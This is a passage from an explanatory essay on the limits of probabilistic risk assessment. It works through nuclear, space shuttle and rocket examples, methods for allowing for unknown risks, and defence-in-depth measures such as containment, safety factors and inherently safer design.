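Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation still did not reflect this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year was a small leak through the stuck relief valve. The study had also drawn attention to station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

Robert Budnitz, one of the study's reviewers, said in a 2015 lecture that it had, in retrospect, missed no important accident sequences. That is true only if the sequences are described broadly. As Bartel notes, the team had identified small leaks as a route to core damage, but not the sequence that occurred at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. The reactor there also had a different design from the two the team had analysed.

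### Three kinds of uncertainty

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty (Drouin et al.), gives separate instructions for each of the three kinds that nuclear analysts distinguish.

**Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the numbers. Analysts replace each single figure with a range of possible values and carry the ranges through the calculation. This can change the answer as well as blur it. Suppose the records for the cut-offs are so thin that the true failure probability is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. The average is still 0.01. But both cut-offs are the same model, so whichever value is right applies to both, and the chance that both fail is

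(0.002² + 0.018²) / 2 = 0.000164

The analyst multiplied 0.01 by 0.01 and got 0.0001. The expected overflow rate is 64% higher than that, even though the cut-offs fail independently once their true failure probability is fixed.

**Model uncertainty** is doubt about how to represent something when experts have not agreed on one approach. For example, they may disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after they lose cooling, or about whether a plant needs one pump or two to survive a certain accident. Analysts usually choose one model, then repeat the calculation with the alternatives to see whether the decision would change.

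**Completeness uncertainty** comes from whatever the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. An owner may have no earthquake model, or may have analysed the plant only at full power. The model may also omit an effect, such as the influence of poor management, because experts have no agreed way to calculate it. Siu lists several such limits in typical American PRAs at the time of Fukushima. These PRAs considered one reactor at a time, running at power, whereas the tsunami struck several reactors at once, some of them already shut down. Other omissions are contributors to risk that nobody has recognised.

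### Screening and bounding

Drouin and colleagues give detailed instructions for handling omissions that analysts know about. The analyst first asks whether the missing item could matter. For example, an analyst assessing a plant in the middle of a desert can leave out avalanches.

If the item could matter, the analyst estimates its risk pessimistically. The most pessimistic method is a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For a fire in one room, the analyst might assume that every fire destroys everything in the room and that the sprinklers never work. If the risk is still negligible, the analyst does not need a detailed fire model.

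Suppose the tank's owner has not modelled aircraft crashes. Crash records suggest that an aircraft would hit a target this size at most once in 20 million years. Even if every hit destroyed the tank, the risk would be at most 0.5% of the calculated overflow risk, so the owner can reasonably leave crashes out.

Under the guidance, reactor analysts may drop an initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years. They may also drop an accident sequence that contributes less than 1% of the core damage risk from its hazard, as long as all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5%. The combined limit prevents analysts from splitting one important scenario into many small ones and dropping them all.

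These methods work well when the analyst knows what is missing and can bound it, but they can fail if the bound is wrong. The guidance defines a "credible" outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. At Buncefield, the experts believed the worst outcome was a pool fire, so a bounding analysis based on their judgement would have left out the vapour cloud explosion. Siu notes that before Fukushima, analysts sometimes dismissed external floods in much the same way.

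Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that analysts cannot screen or bound contributors that nobody has recognised. They suggest other methods, such as safety margins, and refer the reader to a later chapter. That chapter explains how NRC staff review the scope of a PRA and check that owners monitor their plants, but not how large a margin would be enough.

### Why very small results deserve suspicion

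The tank's calculated risk of one overflow in 100,000 years leaves out the possibility that a technician forgets to switch the cut-offs back on. If both cut-offs are off 1 in every 1,000 times the gauge sticks, this mistake causes 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years. The total is then 0.00011 overflows a year, eleven times the calculated figure.

Suppose the owner, unaware of the unlisted risk, buys better switches, wires and valves. The calculated risk falls tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.000001, but the true total falls by only about 8%, from 0.00011 to 0.000101, because the unlisted risk is unchanged.

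The same unlisted cause would hardly matter to a more dangerous tank:

| Calculated risk a year | Unlisted risk a year | True total | Total divided by calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000101 | 101 |

As engineers remove the risks they know about, unknown risks make up a larger share of what remains. A very low calculated risk may mean the plant is very safe, but it may also mean the calculation no longer includes most of the risk.

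Multiplying probabilities easily produces such figures. Six independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands have a combined failure probability of one in a trillion, which few people would believe of any real set of safeguards. In 1965 a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. According to Bartel, the commission recognised that the estimates were far too optimistic and did not publish the report they were meant for.

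NUREG-1855 suggests that when several human errors appear in one accident sequence, analysts should not set their joint probability below 1 in 100,000 without a detailed study of how the errors might be connected. For example, one operator falling ill could cause all of them. The minimum partly allows for links that nobody has modelled.

Elsewhere in the guidance, NRC staff are told to ask for less justification when the calculated risk is far below the acceptance limit, and generally not to audit the PRA if the risk is below the limit by a factor of ten or more. This makes sense for doubts about parameters, because a modest error would not push the result over the limit, but it is less reassuring about missing scenarios, because their omission may be why the calculated risk is low.

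### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A missing scenario is only one way for a calculation to fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert's probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could misrepresent the problem, or somebody could have made an arithmetical mistake. If X is the accident and A means that the analysis is sound, then

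P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A risk assessment gives P(X|A), the probability of the accident (X) given that the analysis is sound (A). The reader wants P(X), the probability of the accident whether or not the analysis is sound. That also depends on how likely the analysis is to be wrong and how likely the accident would be in that case.

For the tank, P(X|A) is 0.00001 in any one year. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the analyst was wrong to treat the cut-offs as independent, and that if so they always fail together. The second cut-off would then add no protection, and the chance of an overflow would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. So

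P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000109

The risk is again about eleven times the calculated figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Checking the independence assumption would be more useful than refining the figure for the wires.

Mistakes can also make a risk look too high, as Science Applications thought had happened in the Reactor Safety Study. But when the calculated figure is tiny, it can be too low by much more than it can be too high. The tank's true risk can be at most 0.00001 lower than calculated, but it could be higher by a hundred times that amount or more.

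Particle physics provides a more extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a collider disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the argument for this figure has a serious flaw, and 1 in a billion that the disaster would happen if it did. The formula then gives about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than the figure in the talk. This is still extremely small and does not show that colliders are dangerous, but it means that 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a believable measure of the risk.

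Published arguments about such risks have changed under criticism. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a safety review in which the physicist Wit Busza and colleagues put an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of a collider destroying the Earth, under one set of assumptions. They lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 after another physicist, Adrian Kent, pointed out problems in their analysis. The new limit was more reassuring, but a tenfold change after one critic's comments shows that the limit was not firm.

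### Giving a probability to something nobody has listed

The formula is a standard result of probability theory, so few people dispute it. It is less clear whether anyone can do more than guess the value of P(X|not A), or of the "other" line in Kaplan and Garrick's table.

On one view, a probability is a long-run frequency, so finding it requires counting cases, and nobody can count the occurrences of a cause that nobody has described. Some experts took a similar position in the 1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a probability for a major reactor accident. Bartel reports that they refused to give a number because doing so would encourage the idea that such a number could be known.

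Others treat a probability as a degree of belief. An engineer can then give a probability to the statement "this tank will overflow next year from a cause that is not on the list" without being able to name the cause. An insurer does something similar when it sells a policy that covers all causes of damage except those it names. Good grounds for such a belief are hard to find. In the experiment with the car that would not start, even mechanics assigned far too low a probability to the "other" category.

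The two views differ less when the analyst counts past analyses instead of causes. Suppose 1,000 similar tanks, each with an approved analysis, ran for ten years, and one overflowed from a cause that its analysis had left out. That is one unforeseen overflow in 10,000 tank-years. One case is very little evidence, and people can disagree about which tanks are similar enough to include, but ordinary failure data has the same problems.

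This gives a probability to unlisted causes as a group. It cannot give one to a particular unlisted cause, because an analyst who could describe the cause well enough to estimate its probability would add it to the list. If a new type of plant has no close counterparts, analysts cannot estimate even the group's probability, because they have no comparable events to count. For such plants, the advice of Lewis and colleagues still seems right. Analysts should state the limits of their knowledge, and nobody should press them for more than a bound. The owner of a new type of tank would then report one overflow in 100,000 years from the listed causes, and state next to the figure that it excludes unlisted causes.

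## How large the unlisted risk has been, and how to allow for it

An owner can honestly state that a risk figure excludes unlisted causes, but readers still won't know how much risk is missing. Older systems offer a rough guide, because years of service have exposed some of the causes their first analyses left out. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares calculated risk with later-revealed risk for the space shuttle, uncrewed rockets and nuclear reactors.

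They use the term **UU risk** for the combined risk from unknown and underappreciated scenarios. Earlier sections called the underappreciated scenarios "underestimated". UU risk is therefore broader than unlisted risk, and the shuttle evidence is mostly about underestimated scenarios.

### The two shuttle accidents

NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. At launch, the orbiter carrying the astronauts was attached to an external fuel tank, with a solid-fuel booster on each side. Workers assembled the boosters from segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked past the O-rings in one of Challenger's boosters and reached the tank, which ruptured. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

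Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. During the climb, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and punctured the heat-resistant panels on the front edge of a wing. The hole did no harm in orbit, but when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot plasma got in through it and the orbiter broke apart, killing another seven people.

In both cases a fault in one part of the vehicle damaged another part. Benjamin and colleagues note that testing subsystems separately tends not to reveal such interactions, and that testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions costs too much to do often.

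They class the risks behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before 1986 that O-rings could fail at low temperatures, and before 2003 that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated these risks largely because earlier flights had gone well, including all 24 before Challenger's last, and because nobody had properly checked the models that predicted damage. The model of foam striking the wing's front edge, for instance, had not been validated over the full range of flight conditions.

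Benjamin and colleagues think that few unknown failure modes remained by the shuttle's first flight, because much of the technology was mature. The launch vehicle drew heavily on the Titan rocket, and NASA had tested new features such as the ceramic heat tiles extensively. But the researchers can judge this only from what was discovered later.

### How far out the shuttle estimates were

Analysts estimated the chance of losing a shuttle crew on one flight several times:

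| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., using engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc., using more failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope PRAs, after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

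After 30 years of shuttle flights, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA recalculated the risk of earlier flights. They took the latest PRA, which included the lessons of both accidents, and adjusted it to match the shuttle's design at the time of each flight. The risk for the first flight came out at about 1 in 12, so the 1982 estimate was too low by a factor of between 80 and 800, and the 1983 estimate by a factor of three.

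The 1995 estimate can't be compared directly with the 1 in 12 figure, because the shuttle had changed. The redesign after Challenger reduced the total risk by about 40%, and new protection on the boosters' nose caps soon reduced the remaining risk by 53%. Together, those changes would lower a risk of 1 in 12 to about 1 in 43, still three times the 1995 estimate.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, reports that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then changed in steps, sometimes upward. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive. More foam then struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%. NASA later reduced the risk by putting vent holes in the foam, but foam damage still led to the loss of Columbia.

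Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much of the risk a good analysis would have missed just before Challenger. Nobody had made a detailed PRA by then, so they constructed a hypothetical one. To represent what a careful analyst would have calculated without knowing about either accident, they took Hamlin's model and replaced the probabilities of debris strikes and catastrophic booster failure with the lower values that analysts assigned after the accidents and the repairs. The actual risk was about five times the risk this analysis gave before Challenger's last flight, and about three times before the 87th flight, in 1997.

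The factor of five may well be too small. The hypothetical analyst has the benefit of everything else that NASA learned in 30 years, which no real analyst had in 1986. The method also counts only the risk that the two accidents revealed, so a hazard that never became apparent in 135 flights would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

However, the figure of 1 in 12 is itself a model's estimate. At that rate, NASA should have expected to lose about two crews in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. If the risk had been only a fifth as large, or 1 in 60, there would still have been about a 34% chance of losing at least one, so the flight record alone is not enough to confirm the factor of five.

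Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, offer another explanation for the optimism of the shuttle PRAs. They say analysts concentrated on hardware and left out human causes. They cite a Titan rocket that tumbled in 1999 and left its satellite in a useless orbit. Somebody had typed a zero instead of a one in the exponent of a number in the flight software, an error that a table of component failure rates would not include. The staff who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice the mistake, and the tests used default values instead of the ones loaded for flight.

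Their own method scores a project on human causes of failure, such as inadequate testing. For the completed Titan IV programme, it gave a failure probability of 4.46%, against an actual rate of 6.67%. The estimate is reasonably close, but they had spent their careers in the launch business and knew the programme's history. They also acknowledge large disparities in the individual scores behind the total.

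### Early launches and later ones

Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough that their failure rate can be calculated directly from launch records. Benjamin and colleagues used records up to 1999 for 19 launch systems, 15 of which had flown at least five times. Of the 75 launches that made up the first five flights of each of those 15 systems, 21 failed, or 28%. Of all 3,665 launches by the 19 systems, about 7% failed.

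The early failures were unevenly spread. Three rocket families, one Russian, one American and one Indian, each lost three of their first five launches, while the shuttle and the Ukrainian Zenit lost none.

Most of these rockets never had a PRA, so the count compares early service with later service, not prediction with experience. Some early failures must have come from causes that engineers had listed but not yet controlled, so the count does not show that three-quarters of the early risk came from unlisted causes.

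To separate known risk from UU risk, the researchers looked at three rocket families in more detail. In effect, they treated the slowly changing failure rate of later years as the known risk and the steep excess at the start as UU risk. They estimated that the total risk was initially about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known risk.

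For Delta the ratio was about one, so there was almost no excess. Delta was based on an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed five times in its first ten launches. By the time Delta flew, engineers had replaced the parts that had proved unreliable on Thor.

These ratios depend on how an analyst measures the initial failure rate. Benjamin and colleagues divided ten failures by the number of launches it took to produce them. Atlas had its first ten failures in 19 launches, a rate of 53%. The team acknowledges that other researchers got significantly higher or lower results from the same records using other methods. More importantly, the team inferred the split from changes in the failure rate and did not check whether anyone had listed the cause of each failure beforehand.

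They found similar ratios in reliability records from outside spaceflight. After allowing for improvements in technology, they estimated that total risk at the start was about six times known risk for hydro-mechanical devices and three times for US Army equipment such as helicopters and missiles.

### Counting melted reactor cores

The Reactor Safety Study offers a better test in one respect, because it made its prediction in advance. It predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide up to the end of 2012. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

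Other reasonable ways of counting give different answers. The researchers treated Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it, but three reactor cores melted there. The prediction was for each reactor's yearly chance of a core melt, so there is a good case for counting all three. Roughly 430 reactors have also been running since 2012 without another core melt, which brings the total to about 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026.

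| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Multiple of the predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents to 2012 | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted cores to 2012 | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 |
| Accidents to 2026 | 3 | About 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 2.9 |
| Melted cores to 2026 | 5 | About 21,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 4.8 |
| US accidents to 2026 | 1 | About 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |

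The last row uses only American experience because the prediction was for American plants, which did not resemble the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl. This leaves only one accident to count. None of the rows includes smaller accidents in which part of the fuel melted, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966.

With so few accidents, chance matters a lot. Even if the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents in 21,000 reactor-years would have been about 9%. The record is evidence that the prediction was too low, but not proof.

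Benjamin and colleagues attributed only one of the accidents, Fukushima, to known risks. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and the study had not allowed for this. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. By this count, known risks caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the predicted rate.

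This result depends on not counting the Fukushima tsunami as an underappreciated risk, though many people would. The researchers mention this view but say that one accident cannot show whether the estimate was wrong or the plant was unlucky.

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which suggests that the total risk in 1975 could have been as much as ten times the predicted figure. But any accident rate looks high if you stop counting soon after an accident, so the factor of ten deserves less weight than the factor of four.

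### Multiplying by a margin

Engineers already keep reserves against many kinds of bad surprise. Spacecraft designers leave some of the permitted mass unused, and managers hold back part of the budget. They have good reason to, since the shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its 1970 estimate after inflation, and by 2013 the James Webb Space Telescope was expected to cost 3.6 times its 1996 estimate. Benjamin and colleagues point out that agencies setting limits on accident probability have not usually required a similar reserve, and propose a margin that depends on the type of project.

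NASA (2014) gives the arithmetic in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*. Suppose the highest tolerable chance of losing a vehicle is 0.01 per flight, and the total risk of similar vehicles has been about five times the known risk. The designers must then show that the risk from known causes is no more than

0.01 / 5 = 0.002

The remaining 0.008 is the allowance for UU risk. The handbook suggests these factors for a system that has not yet flown, apart from the first row:

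| Factor | Type of system | Experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights by the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 3 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure or stronger pressure offset by putting safety first | Atlas, and the shuttle if it had flown with the improvements made after Columbia |
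| About 5 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle |
| About 10 | Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, and safety well behind cost or schedule | Molniya and Soyuz |

The handbook also takes into account how tightly the parts of the system depend on one another and whether managers listen to their staff.

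A project manager can apply this table in an afternoon, and even a rough margin is better than implicitly assuming that UU risk is zero. The ranking is also plausible. In one established method for estimating human error, a continuous shortage of time makes errors five times as likely. But most rows rest on one or two programmes, which differed in many ways, so nobody can tell from them whether Soyuz did worse than Delta because of haste, new technology or management. The table also gives a factor of 2 for systems like Delta, although the researchers' estimate for Delta itself was about 1. NASA warns that it uses the example to illustrate a method, not to argue for particular values.

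The margin is a best estimate, so the real UU risk could easily be larger. NASA's mass margins, by contrast, are meant to give high confidence that a spacecraft will not be too heavy. The handbook describes UU risk as too uncertain to justify a high-confidence figure. A vehicle that only just meets its requirement may therefore have a considerable chance of exceeding the tolerable risk.

A more basic objection is that the allowance shrinks whenever the calculated risk does. For the fuel tank, a factor of 5 would allow for 40 unlisted overflows in a million years, but the forgotten cut-offs alone cause 100. After the owner buys better parts, the allowance falls to 4, while the forgotten cut-offs still cause 100.

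Benjamin and colleagues reply that safety improvements often protect against more than the hazard that prompted them. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in flight to look for foam damage, which also helped protect crews against micrometeoroid damage. After Three Mile Island, better control rooms helped operators deal with many kinds of accident. In such cases known and unknown risks decrease together, so it makes sense to allow for the unknown risk by multiplying the known risk by a factor.

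They accept that this does not work when engineers fix one narrow problem, as the tank's owner did. A careful user of the table would therefore check how the calculated risk became so low before multiplying it by a factor. The factors are also meant for a full PRA, so they cannot make up for an analysis that deliberately leaves out an important source of risk.

### Working back from the total

A second approach starts with a judgement about the total risk and works back to the part the analysis missed. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) adds an event called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree and joins it to the known causes through an OR gate.

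Let P_K be the probability of failure from known causes, P_U the probability from unknown causes, and P_T the total. If the two kinds of cause are independent, the system survives only if it escapes both:

1 − P_T = (1 − P_K)(1 − P_U)

Dividing both sides by (1 − P_K) and rearranging gives

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

Suppose a PRA of a new rocket gives a 0.1 probability of failure from known causes, but the record of similar rockets suggests a total of 0.3. Then

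P_U = (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

On this estimate, unknown causes are more than twice as likely as known ones to make a launch fail. The probability of failure from unknown causes is slightly more than 0.2 because about 2% of launches would have both kinds of failure, and the total counts those launches only once. When the probabilities are very small, the overlap is negligible, and an analyst can subtract the known probability from the total.

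The formula also works as a check. If the PRA figure is higher than the judged total, P_U comes out negative, which is impossible, so either the PRA figure is too high or the judged total is too low.

In practice nobody knows P_K or P_T exactly, so Everett and Dezfuli replace each with a range of possible values. They also use Bayesian updating to revise the belief about the total once the PRA is finished. For this, the analysts estimate how complete such an analysis usually is, meaning the share of the total risk that it finds. If they expect it to find about 30%, a result of 0.1 implies a total of about 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, close to the 0.3 they believed beforehand. A result of 0.01 would imply a total of about 0.033, which conflicts with 0.3. The analysts would then combine the two figures, giving more weight to the one they were surer of.

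Unlike a fixed margin, the estimate can change with experience. A run of successful flights makes a large unknown risk less likely, but has little effect on an ordinary PRA. Analysts can also add an "unknown causes" event to each subsystem and spend more on testing the subsystems where they suspect the most is missing. This takes many judgements, however, because analysts must estimate each event's total probability and how complete the analysis beneath it is.

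The independence assumption is also open to question. Everett and Dezfuli defend it by saying that engineers have studied the known causes well, so the unknown ones are probably unrelated to them. But they accept that uncertainty about the two probabilities may be strongly linked, because a badly managed factory could make both kinds of cause more likely.

The formula's greatest weakness is P_T, which is a judgement. P_U is only what remains after the analyst removes the calculated P_K from P_T, so the formula contains no separate evidence about unknown causes. With P_K still at 0.1, lowering P_T from 0.3 to 0.2 halves P_U to 0.11, and raising P_T to 0.4 increases P_U to 0.33.

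Everett and Dezfuli reply that most new designs develop from older ones, so experts usually have some basis for a judgement. Launch failure rates have historically levelled off at around 1 in 200, so nobody should readily believe that a new rocket will fail less than once in 500 launches. The shuttle gives this argument some support, because the 1983 estimate, which relied more on past data, was far closer to the retrospective figure than the estimate based on engineering judgement.

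But experts can also disagree enormously. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, written for the official investigation of Challenger, Feynman reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Using the managers' figure as P_T in the formula would have left almost no probability for unknown causes.

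Both methods therefore work best for a modest change to a familiar design. A system with radically new technology probably has more unknown failure modes, and there are fewer similar systems from which to estimate the total or choose a factor.

### What NASA asks for now

In NASA's current guidance, the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) call risk estimates that use only identified scenarios "systematically non-conservative", meaning that they consistently understate the risk. They write that estimates of safety, cost, schedule and security risk must include margin factors for UU risk. In their example, a simulation gives a 0.01 chance of losing a crew, which they multiply by five because the mission is very complex and uses new technology. Managers should compare the resulting 0.05 with the limit.

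The handbook tells analysts to look for warning signs that have accompanied UU risk in the past, such as complexity, novelty, schedule pressure and poor management, and then to compare past results with the calculated risk. If a project's calculated cost is $2 billion but similar projects suggest $3 billion, for example, the allowance is $1 billion. The handbook has no fixed table of factors like the one from 2014. Analysts choose the warning signs by studying historical data and asking experts, and the handbook permits narrower coverage for less important projects.

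This is clearly better than ignoring the problem, but the evidence behind it has not grown much. Dezfuli and colleagues still base the factor of five on the work by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. They say that UU risk may be "as much as four times" the known risk, whereas the earlier researchers considered four typical of complex new systems and allowed for up to nine.

NASA's planned Moon landings show how much still depends on judgement. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026), the threshold for the risk of losing a crew on the first two landings is about 1 in 30 for the whole mission. If the total risk were five times the calculated risk from known causes, the calculated risk would have to be no more than 1 in 150 to meet that threshold.

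Suppose a PRA gives exactly that figure, and an analyst uses Everett and Dezfuli's formula to estimate the remaining risk. The landers need refuelling in space, so no earlier spacecraft is a close match. Spaceflight Now puts the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10 and the actual risk to shuttle crews at 1 in 70. The risk from unknown causes is about 1 in 11 if the analyst uses Apollo as the guide to the total risk, or about 1 in 130 using the shuttle.

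## How defence in depth protects against causes nobody listed

A margin for UU risk makes the target for a design stricter but does not specify what to build. To decide that, engineers rely mainly on **defence in depth**, the use of successive, supposedly independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. A layer can stop an accident with an unforeseen cause if it responds to the danger itself and that cause has not also disabled the layer.

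### The five levels

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes international safety standards for reactors, describes five levels of defence, each there in case the ones before it fail. The last column shows what the levels could look like at the fuel tank.

| Level | Aim | At a reactor | At the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent disturbances | Cautious design, good materials, trained staff | A reliable gauge |
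| 2 | Catch disturbances early | Control systems and alarms | An alarm for unusually high fuel |
| 3 | Control the accidents in the design basis | Emergency pumps that cool the core after a pipe breaks | The two cut-offs |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | A containment building that holds in radioactive material after the core melts | A wall around the tank to hold spilt fuel |
| 5 | Protect people from what escapes | Evacuation and iodine tablets | The fire brigade |

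The early levels depend heavily on the list of failure modes, because engineers cannot size an emergency pump without some idea of what it must handle. They design the last two levels assuming that the earlier protection has failed, for whatever reason.

### Holding in the release

A containment building is a thick shell of concrete or steel around the reactor. It holds in steam and radioactive material whether a pipe broke, a valve stuck or an operator made a mistake. About ten hours into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, hydrogen from the overheated fuel burned inside the building, and the pressure briefly rose by about 28 pounds per square inch, nearly two atmospheres. The designers had sized the building for the steam from a large pipe break, but it could also withstand the same pressure from burning gas, and most of the radioactive material stayed inside.

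The wall around the fuel tank works the same way. If a technician forgets to switch the cut-offs back on, or a new additive gums up their seals, the fuel overflows and collects behind the wall. An engineer designing the wall needs to know how much fuel the tank holds, but doesn't need to foresee either cause.

The engineer still needs a list of ways that fuel could get past the wall, though a much shorter one. That list can have gaps too. Buncefield had walls around its tanks, but the petrol vapour drifted over them.

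Similarly, American rules for new reactors make limiting the release of radioactive material the primary safety function (eCFR, 2026). The NRC explains that radiation is the hazard all commercial nuclear plants share, so the rule can apply to designs that otherwise have little in common.

### Spare strength

A **safety factor** is the strength of a structure divided by the load engineers expect it to carry. If they expect a cable to carry 10 tonnes and it breaks at 60, its safety factor is six.

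John Roebling designed the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be six times as strong as necessary. In 1878 his son Washington, who had taken over as chief engineer, discovered that a contractor had been supplying wire that inspectors had rejected. Much of it was already in the cables, and nobody could take it out. Washington calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary, and had the contractor add about 150 good wires to each. The bridge opened in 1883 and still carries traffic. The spare strength covered the effects of the fraud, which a calculation of loads would not have included.

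The philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2011 that engineers should keep safety factors even where they can calculate the probability of failure, partly because a factor also covers hazards that nobody can assign a probability to. This is a good argument, but a safety factor mainly helps when a structure is weaker, or a load heavier, than expected. An airliner's structure has to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, but that margin did not help Flight 38 when ice blocked its fuel. The tear straps on Aloha's 737 had a generous margin for one long crack, but the design had not allowed for many short cracks joining up.

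Extra strength also adds expense and weight. An aircraft with a bridge's safety factor would be too heavy to be useful, so aircraft engineers use a smaller factor and rely more on testing and inspection.

### Removing the dangerous material

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, thought that engineers were too quick to add protection against hazards they could have removed. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and Kletz responded with a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". The approach became known as **inherently safer design**. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant to give people fewer chances to make mistakes.

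The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 shows how storing less of a hazardous chemical could limit the harm from an accident. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but none of them was ready for use. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, which the plant made and then used to produce pesticide, and it was stored for convenience. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, there would have been little to escape, however the water got in.

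Removing a hazardous substance is more dependable than adding another cut-off, because a cut-off needs maintenance and someone can forget to switch it back on. But replacing a substance can exchange a known hazard for an unknown one. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers began to replace ammonia and other toxic gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither toxic nor flammable. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not describe how these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Keeping less of a substance is less likely to introduce unforeseen hazards, although a depot with a smaller fuel tank needs more deliveries to supply the same customers.

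### Treating the symptoms first

Emergency procedures can also be written so that they don't depend on a particular cause. Before Three Mile Island, American plants typically had a separate procedure for each kind of accident, so operators had to identify the accident before they knew which instructions to follow. If they identified it wrongly, or if no procedure had been written for it, the instructions they followed could make matters worse. At Three Mile Island, operators who thought the cooling system was too full cut back the flow of water that the core needed.

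Afterwards the NRC required plants to write symptom-based procedures. Operators watch a few functions that keep the fuel safe, such as stopping the chain reaction, keeping the core under water and carrying heat away. If one of these functions deteriorates, they restore it by whatever means they have and look for the cause later. For example, they compare the temperature of the cooling water with its boiling point at the current pressure. If the water is too close to boiling, they keep the emergency pumps running, even if another instrument indicates that the system is full.

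Westinghouse, which designed many American reactors, chose six safety functions. That number stays the same however many causes there are, so operators can start to respond to an accident that nobody has analysed. They still need working instruments to see the symptoms, and equipment that can restore the lost function.

### When failures are shared

The tank's PRA put the chance of both cut-off switches failing at 1 in 10,000. That figure excludes **common-cause failures**, in which a single cause disables several redundant parts, as the additive does to both switches.

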